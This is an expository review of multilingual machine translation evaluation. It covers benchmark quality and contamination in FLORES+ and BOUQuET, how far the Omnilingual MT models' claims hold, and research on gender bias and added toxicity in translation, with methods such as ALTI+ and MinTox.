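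Independent researchers have confirmed part of this criticism. *Languages Still Left Behind* (2025) reports a new human assessment of four languages in FLORES+, and all four fell below the advertised 90% standard. Assessors found many of the English sentences too specialised or too tied to one culture to translate naturally. In another experiment, "translations" that only copied the names from the source sentence still received noticeable BLEU and chrF++ scores.

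The evidence on contamination is mixed. *When Flores Bloomz Wrong* (2026) points out that the disclosed training data of Bloomz, an open multilingual model, included FLORES. *Explaining and Mitigating Crosslingual Tokenizer Inequities* (2025) describes a search of one training collection for the openings of FLORES sentences. The search found none for 72% of 208 languages, and many only for Samoan. *Cultivar* (2026) compares models' scores on FLORES and on localised versions of its sentences. Most scores changed by less than 2 BLEU, but two fell by more than 8. Those two models did not reproduce FLORES wording unusually often, so they may have adapted to the style of the test without memorising it. A high FLORES score is therefore suspect for some models but not all.

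The team created BOUQuET, a dataset of paragraphs that linguists wrote from scratch in eight languages other than English, including Egyptian Arabic, Hindi and Indonesian. The linguists also added English translations and notes on context and formality. The paragraphs cover eight domains, such as conversation, social posts and instructions. By March 2026 the dataset was available in 275 languages, 18 of which came entirely from volunteers and partners. Translators could work from whichever major language they knew best, and the team found that suppliers who relied only on English delivered worse translations at higher cost.

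BOUQuET is public, so future models may train on it too. The team that built the OMT models also created BOUQuET, but their models score higher on average than the other systems on FLORES+ as well.

### How far the claims for 1,600 languages hold

The three test sets together cover about 1,700 language varieties. FLORES+ has 213 and BOUQuET 275, so for at least 1,200 varieties the only test text comes from the Bible. The team kept the Gospel of John for testing and trained on other books. But about 30% of John's verses closely match the meaning of verses elsewhere, and Alastruey and colleagues accept that the models have probably seen the entire Bible. Good results on this text are weak evidence of how well a model would translate a conversation or a medical leaflet.

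The claim that the number of languages "understood sufficiently well" rose from about 200 to over 400 concerns translation into English and rests on a chain of estimates. The team scored Bible translations with MetricX, an automatic measure, and converted the results to the human five-point scale using ratings of BOUQuET sentences. OMT-LLaMA passed a threshold of 2.5 in 440 languages and OMT-NLLB in 416, compared with 221 for NLLB-200. A score of 2.5 means roughly that the core meaning survives in most sentences, and it is below the 3 that counted as acceptable in the NLLB evaluation. At a threshold of 3.5, all three models passed in about 130 languages, so Omnilingual MT roughly doubled the number of languages with passable translation into English but did not increase the number with good translation.

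Producing a language is harder than understanding it, because the model has to supply the words and grammar itself. In translations of the Bible out of English, other systems stayed above near-random quality for 300 to 400 languages, and the OMT models did so for about 1,200. The claim of "non-trivial" translation into 1,200 languages is based on this result, and "non-trivial" is a low standard. Alastruey and colleagues acknowledge that no automatic measure can determine whether text in these languages is grammatical or natural.

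BOUQuET allows a fairer comparison on ordinary text. These are average chrF++ scores:

| System | Parameters | Into English | Out of English |
|---|---|---|---|
| OMT-LLaMA | 8 billion | 40.6 | 32.8 |
| OMT-NLLB | 3 billion | 41.3 | 31.9 |
| OMT-LLaMA | 1 billion | 37.9 | 29.1 |
| NLLB-200 | 3 billion | 37.9 | 31.3 |
| Llama 3 | 70 billion | 37.6 | 28.2 |

The claim that models of 1 to 8 billion parameters match or beat one of 70 billion holds for these averages, but not for every group of languages. For the 53 BOUQuET varieties with almost no translated training text, Llama 3 scored 24.0 into English and 14.3 out of it, while the larger version of OMT-LLaMA scored 21.6 and 12.6. The table also shows that translation out of English had improved little in almost four years, with the best new model only 1.5 points ahead of a small version of NLLB-200.

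Human ratings are the strongest evidence of progress, since they also used BOUQuET text. Raters compared OMT-LLaMA with the strongest competing system in 57 directions, and it won in 44, with a mean of 3.38 out of 5 against 2.67. The gap was widest for translation from larger into smaller languages, at 2.99 against 1.61. OMT-LLaMA still got many of these sentences wrong, and in a few directions, such as Spanish to Tzotzil (a Mayan language of Mexico), most translations from both systems got the lowest mark.

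No outside group appears to have published an evaluation of the OMT models. The paper makes the test sets freely available but provides only reproducible recipes for the models, which makes independent testing difficult. Outside researchers have already used BOUQuET. *ReMova* (2026) uses it to measure translation from English into Belarusian, where NLLB-200 scored 27.2 BLEU and Google's MADLAD-400 scored 21.8. *OmnilingualGAIA2* (2026) describes choosing between Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6, the two open models that ranked highest on BOUQuET for the study's ten target languages. Both are general-purpose models that the OMT comparison did not include, so the advantage of small specialised models over general ones still needs testing against newer competitors.

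## Tests for gender bias and toxic errors in translation

The English word "doctor" can refer to a man or a woman, but a Spanish translation has to use either "el doctor" or "la doctora". Translation systems tend to choose the masculine even when the sentence rules it out. *Evaluating Gender Bias in Machine Translation* (Stanovsky, Smith and Zettlemoyer, 2019) gives the example "The doctor asked the nurse to help her in the operation". "Her" refers to the doctor, but the Spanish output made the doctor male ("el doctor") and the nurse female ("la enfermera").

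Their test set, WinoMT, has 3,888 sentences of this kind. Google Translate used the right gender in 53.1% of cases for Spanish and 37.7% for Russian, and all four commercial systems did worse on roles that went against stereotype. When the researchers put "pretty" before the women's occupations and "handsome" before the men's, Google's accuracy in Spanish rose by about 10 percentage points. The system evidently relied more on stereotyped associations than on whom "her" referred to.

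In the same year Costa-jussà co-organised the first Workshop on Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing, held in Florence. She was still co-editing the workshop's proceedings in 2025.

### Early work at UPC

At the first workshop, Joel Escudé Font and Costa-jussà presented a possible remedy in *Equalizing Gender Bias in Neural Machine Translation with Word Embeddings Techniques*. A word embedding is a list of numbers that represents a word, and words that occur in similar contexts get similar numbers. If the training text mentions male doctors more often, "doctor" ends up closer to "he" than to "she". One debiasing method estimates a gender direction g, of length 1, from pairs such as "he" and "she", and subtracts it from the embedding w of every word that should be neutral:

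w′ = w − (w · g) g

The new embedding w′ has no component in the gender direction. Escudé Font and Costa-jussà trained English-to-Spanish systems on embeddings debiased in two ways. BLEU rose by up to one point, and the systems' translations of a test set of occupations showed less gender bias. Stanovsky and colleagues, however, cite a paper from the same year in which Hila Gonen and Yoav Goldberg argued that such methods hide the bias in embeddings without removing it.

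Costa-jussà, Escolano and four colleagues next studied network design in *Gender Bias in Multilingual Neural Machine Translation* (2020). They compared LUNAR's language-specific modules with a shared encoder-decoder trained on the same data. The separate modules showed less bias in four language pairs, though that is limited evidence for a general rule about architecture. The embeddings from the separate modules also contained more information about gender. This makes sense for sentences like the one about the doctor, where a system needs that information to connect "her" with the right person, so removing it from embeddings is not obviously the right goal.

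### Multilingual HolisticBias

WinoMT covers only occupations and eight target languages. In *Multilingual Holistic Bias*, Costa-jussà, Andrews and colleagues at Meta (2023) built a test with a much wider range. They started from HolisticBias, an English dataset that combines sentence templates, nouns and nearly 600 descriptors of people, such as "disabled" or "wealthy". They selected 118 descriptors from 13 demographic categories and put them into three templates, such as "I'm a … person". Removing nonsensical combinations left 325 English sentences.

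Linguists translated these sentences into 50 languages, with separate masculine and feminine versions where the language distinguishes them. The resulting dataset has 20,459 sentences. Under the guidelines, the linguists had to look descriptors up in dictionaries or encyclopedias rather than rely on their own experience, which might be biased. The team deliberately favored difficult descriptors. It picked 44 because they had most often led to toxic words in NLLB translations, 45 because their translations were unstable, and only 29 at random.

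The team tested NLLB-200 on the 26 languages with enough masculine translations. (The paper describes the model as having 3 billion parameters, but links to a version with 600 million.) They scored each translation from English against both a masculine and a feminine reference. The masculine score was more than 8 spBLEU higher on average, with gaps of 22.6 for Spanish and 26.4 for Arabic. Accepting either reference raised the score by only 0.7 over the masculine reference alone, so the output seldom matched the feminine reference where the two differed. The exceptions followed stereotypes, with NLLB-200 translating "homemaker" into Spanish as the feminine "una ama de casa", but "alcoholic" as the masculine "un alcohólico".

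For translation into English, the team varied the gender of the source sentences and kept the same English reference. Translations of masculine sources scored 3.8 spBLEU higher on average. In one case, the system correctly translated the masculine "Tengo amigos huérfanos" as "I have friends who are orphans", but used "widows" instead of "orphans" for the feminine version.

The smaller gap is more serious. An English sentence that leaves gender open can correctly become masculine in Spanish, so the 8-point gap reflects a preference for the masculine rather than errors. Costa-jussà and colleagues add that a masculine plural such as "amigos" can also refer to a mixed group. But a feminine Spanish sentence has the same English translation as its masculine counterpart, so a lower score for the feminine sentence means that the system translated it less accurately.

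The same bias appeared in LASER, the encoder family behind NLLB's search for translated sentences. For 18 languages, it placed masculine translations significantly closer to the neutral English sentence than feminine ones. The average difference in similarity was at most 0.04. The search uses a threshold to decide which sentence pairs to keep, so even a small difference could favour masculine sentences in the training data. The team did not test whether it did.

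The 2023 team translated whole sentences because grammar differs too much between languages to translate templates directly. The follow-up paper, *Towards Massive Multilingual Holistic Bias* (2024), returned to templates, but translated patterns, nouns and descriptors separately and then combined them. This allows tests of gender bias on more than 30 times as many sentences.

### From scores to effects on people

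Template sentences are short, which inflates differences between scores. "Yo soy un alcohólico" and "Yo soy una alcohólica" differ in two of their four words, although only the gender has changed. The same difference would affect the score much less in a 25-word news sentence. A gap in spBLEU therefore doesn't measure how much trouble the bias causes a user.

In *What the Harm?* (2024), Savoldi, Papi and colleagues measured the extra work that gender bias in machine translation creates. They asked 88 people, most of them professional translators, to correct Google Translate's output from English into Italian, Spanish or German. For each sentence, one participant made the references to people feminine and another made them masculine. A set of 250 sentences took an average of 2 hours 27 minutes for the feminine version and 1 hour 8 minutes for the masculine. The feminine version also needed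 more than three times as much editing on average according to the results table, or four times according to the introduction. Even when the English sentence made the gender clear, the feminine version took 36% longer.

The study also compared this extra work with the gap in BLEU between masculine and feminine references, sentence by sentence. The correlation was only −0.19 for editing and −0.18 for time. So automatic scores can reveal a bias toward the masculine, but they are a poor guide to how much extra work it causes. Every sentence in the study mentioned a person whose gender mattered, so the results apply to texts such as biographies and CVs. In most other texts the extra work would be smaller.

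In *Gender Bias in MT for a Genderless Language*, Murillo, Perez-de-Viñaspre and Perez (2026) applied the 2023 method to real sentences. They took 363 Spanish and 155 English sentences from FLORES+, made a masculine and a feminine version of each, and had 15 systems translate both into Basque, which has no grammatical gender. From Spanish, the two versions' scores differed by less than half a chrF++ point for every system, and few differences were statistically significant. From English, NLLB-200 scored 1.5 points higher on the feminine sentences.

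In the opposite direction, from Basque into Spanish and French, all the systems overused masculine forms for gender-neutral occupations. They made housekeepers masculine far too often, although 96.5% of housekeepers in the Basque Country are women. The preference for the masculine thus persisted in a new language and with much newer systems, while the loss of accuracy on feminine sources almost disappeared. The second result makes it unlikely that the gap of 3.8 points is typical of ordinary text, but it does not refute the 2023 finding, because the target language and the scores were different.

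### Added toxicity and source contribution

A translation can also insult someone the source describes neutrally. NLLB-200 translated "gangly", in a sentence about a child, with a Catalan word meaning "bastard". In *Toxicity in Multilingual Machine Translation at Scale*, Costa-jussà, Smith and colleagues (2022) looked for such added toxicity by translating all 472,991 English sentences of HolisticBias into 164 languages. A program called ETOX flagged every translation containing a word from a list of insults, profanities and similar terms in that language. It found no such words in the English sentences, so the system had added any toxic word that ETOX correctly flagged.

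The rate of toxic errors ranged from 0% to 5%, and only 13 languages reached 1% or more. The upper limit partly reflects the method, because the team had excluded languages with rates above 5%, judging their word lists faulty. Among the demographic categories, sexual orientation had the highest rate, at 1.5%, but the rate for invented words was higher, at 3.0%. A language's rate had no visible relation to its general translation quality (the correlation was −0.06). An ordinary test set would have missed the problem almost entirely, since human checkers confirmed only five toxic items in the FLORES-200 translations across the languages they examined.

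Native speakers also checked the HolisticBias results in eight output languages. In Catalan, Spanish, French and Basque, more than 99% of the flagged translations were truly toxic. False alarms made up 59% of the flagged translations in Simplified Chinese and 36% in Western Persian. In samples of unflagged translations, the checkers found that at most 2.9% should have been flagged. However, the instructions limited them to variants of words already on the lists, so this figure doesn't cover insults with no variant there.

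To find out where the toxic words came from, the team used ALTI+, an interpretability method that Ferrando, Costa-jussà and three colleagues had developed. For each layer of the network, ALTI+ estimates how much every word's representation draws on each representation in the layer before. It then follows these shares back to the input. If a word's final representation draws half on an intermediate one, which in turn draws 40% on "chubby", that path gives "chubby" a share of 20%. Adding up all the paths gives a share r(t, s) of output word t for every source word s. The source contribution to output word t is the sum over all S source words:

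C(t) = r(t, 1) + r(t, 2) + … + r(t, S)

If three source words have shares of 20%, 10% and 5%, the source contribution is 35%, and the other 65% comes from words the decoder has already generated. The team treated source contributions below 40% as a sign of hallucination, in which the model relies too little on the source and continues its own text. A toxic word with a high source contribution is more likely to be a mistranslation, as "gangly" was.

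Source contribution differed significantly between toxic and non-toxic translations in 84% of the languages with toxic output. The paper's statement that source contribution and toxicity correlate in 84% of languages is based on this result, but the difference was tiny. Words that translated a descriptor had an average source contribution of 40.1% when they were toxic and 40.7% when they were not. With so many sentences, even a very small difference can be statistically significant. About 46% of the toxic words were above the 40% threshold, so mistranslation probably accounts for a large part of the problem.

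A second measure, of how stable a translation is, made the signal somewhat stronger. The team looked at how the system translated each descriptor as the noun changed, for example from "parent" to "grandfather", and calculated the Gini impurity:

G = 1 − (p₁² + p₂² + … + pₖ²)

Each p is the share of cases in which the system used a given translation. G is 0 if the translation never changes and 0.9 if ten translations are equally common. Where G was above 0.9 and source contribution was below 40%, 0.60% of translations had a toxic word for the descriptor, twice the overall rate. Because more than 99% of translations even in this group had no such word, Costa-jussà and colleagues present the method as a way to explain toxicity rather than detect it.

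### Removing toxic words during translation

Meta had already removed sentence pairs with toxic words on only one side from its training data, but changing that filter requires retraining the system. *ReSeTOX* (García Gilabert, Escolano and Costa-jussà, 2023) instead intervenes during translation. When a toxic word appears, it adjusts the decoder's internal attention values to make toxic words less likely without moving too far from the original translation. This reduced added toxicity by 57% on average across 164 languages.

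A simpler method followed in the same year. MinTox, which Costa-jussà, Dale and colleagues (2023) describe in *Added Toxicity Mitigation at Inference Time for Multimodal and Massively Multilingual Translation*, works in four steps:

1. The system translates the sentence as usual.
2. ETOX checks the translation, and if it finds no toxic word, the translation stands.
3. If it finds one, it checks the source. A toxic source also leaves the translation unchanged.
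4. If the source is clean, the system translates it again with the toxic word banned.

On HolisticBias, MinTox lowered the share of toxic text translations from 0.407% to 0.030%, compared with 0.232% for ReSeTOX. It also lowered the BLEU score on FLORES-200 by about 0.7 points. When the team then applied MinTox to SeamlessM4T, the reduction in toxicity was at least 83% for text output but only 24% to 54% for speech, because the ban applies to an intermediate text and cannot control the later steps that produce sound. The paper's overall range of 25% to 95% comes from these results.

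MinTox bans words from the same lists that the evaluation uses to identify toxicity, so some of the improvement is built in. A manual check is more convincing. Authors who were native speakers confirmed 231 toxic Catalan translations in SeamlessM4T's output for HolisticBias before MinTox and 21 afterwards. In Spanish, the number fell from 826 to 59, plus 17 that ETOX had missed.

Many of the new translations were still wrong. In Catalan, the translation of "hunky grandma" replaced "idiota" with "burra", an insult that was not on the list. The translation of "hearing-impaired girl" no longer contained an insult but became "una noia de l'herring", which is nonsense. Costa-jussà and colleagues trace many such errors to rare words that the model cannot translate. They suggest giving it something like a dictionary, which would address the cause in a way that banning words does not. Meta nevertheless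 used MinTox in its next speech translation system, according to *Seamless* (2023).

### Toxicity detection after word lists

Word lists cannot recognise sarcasm or a hostile tone. MuTox, a classifier that Costa-jussà and colleagues introduced in 2024, instead assesses a whole written or spoken sentence using the numbers an encoder produces for it. *ToxicTone* (2025), by other researchers, presents a dataset of Mandarin speech labelled for toxic tone as well as toxic content. The paper calls MuTox the state of the art and tests it alongside ETOX for comparison.

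Using speech may also make toxicity detection fairer. Text classifiers often flag harmless sentences as toxic because they mention a demographic group. In *On the Role of Speech Data in Reducing Toxicity Detection Bias* (2025), Samuel Bell, Costa-jussà and colleagues found less of this bias in classifiers that were given the audio.

*Translate, then Detect* (2025) examines another way to cover languages without their own classifier, which is to translate the text into a language that has one. The errors described above then affect detection too, since the classifier will flag a harmless text if the translation adds an insult and miss any insult that the translation drops.

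OmniTOX, part of the Omnilingual MT project, is the successor to MuTox. Charles-Eric Saint-James developed it by adding a small classifier to the OmniSONAR encoder, which covers 1,600 languages. Alastruey and colleagues evaluated it with the ROC AUC, the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen toxic sentence higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, which is 0.5 for guessing. Across 30 languages, OmniTOX averaged 0.86 and MuTox 0.80. About 90% of the improvement in the overall score came from the new encoder.

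A version trained only on English and Spanish still averaged 0.82, which is good evidence that the method transfers to languages without training examples. But all the tests were in those 30 languages, where the lowest score was 0.66, and the claim that the method covers the other 1,570 or so is an extrapolation.

The team used OmniTOX to compare the toxicity of each source sentence with that of its translation. Because the classifier gives systematically higher scores in some languages than in others, they first subtracted the language's average score μ from each raw score z:

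Δ = (z_translation − μ_translation) − (z_source − μ_source)

They flagged a translation if Δ exceeded a threshold and the classifier put the probability that the translation was toxic above 20%. On BOUQuET, in 207 languages, the rates were as follows:

| System | Flagged into English | Flagged out of English |
|---|---|---|
| NLLB-200 (3 billion parameters) | 1.10% | 0.07% |
| OMT-NLLB | 0.69% | 0.04% |
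| OMT-LLaMA | 0.52% | 0.06% |
| Gemma 3 (27 billion parameters) | 0.25% | 0.06% |

Alastruey and colleagues conclude that none of the systems adds toxicity to a meaningful extent, which is reassuring for ordinary text. But BOUQuET consists of harmless sentences not designed to provoke insults, and the team also used it to set the averages and thresholds. They concede that it may be as poor at triggering added toxicity as FLORES+. The earlier study found the problem by translating descriptions of people, and the new models have no published results on that test.

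### Positions on fairness

In the toxicity study, Costa-jussà and colleagues recommend removing from training data any mistranslations that add toxicity, reducing hallucination, and checking translations that change when an unrelated word changes. They say that their aim is faithfulness to the source and that they do not intend their word lists for suppressing toxic language in general. MinTox follows the same principle by leaving a translation unchanged when its source is toxic.

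Dropping an insult in translation is also an error, but the group has worked much less on it. Alastruey and colleagues justify this by saying that, in their experience, users mind added toxicity more. They also warn that what counts as toxic depends on culture, and that OmniTOX may lean towards Western norms because about 40% of its training examples are in English or Spanish. The 2022 paper had raised a similar concern about its word lists, most of which began as translations of an English list.

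Costa-jussà and colleagues argue that gender bias must be measured properly before it is mitigated, and they invited others to extend their dataset so that it could become a standard test. They compared only masculine and feminine forms, leaving neutral forms to later work.
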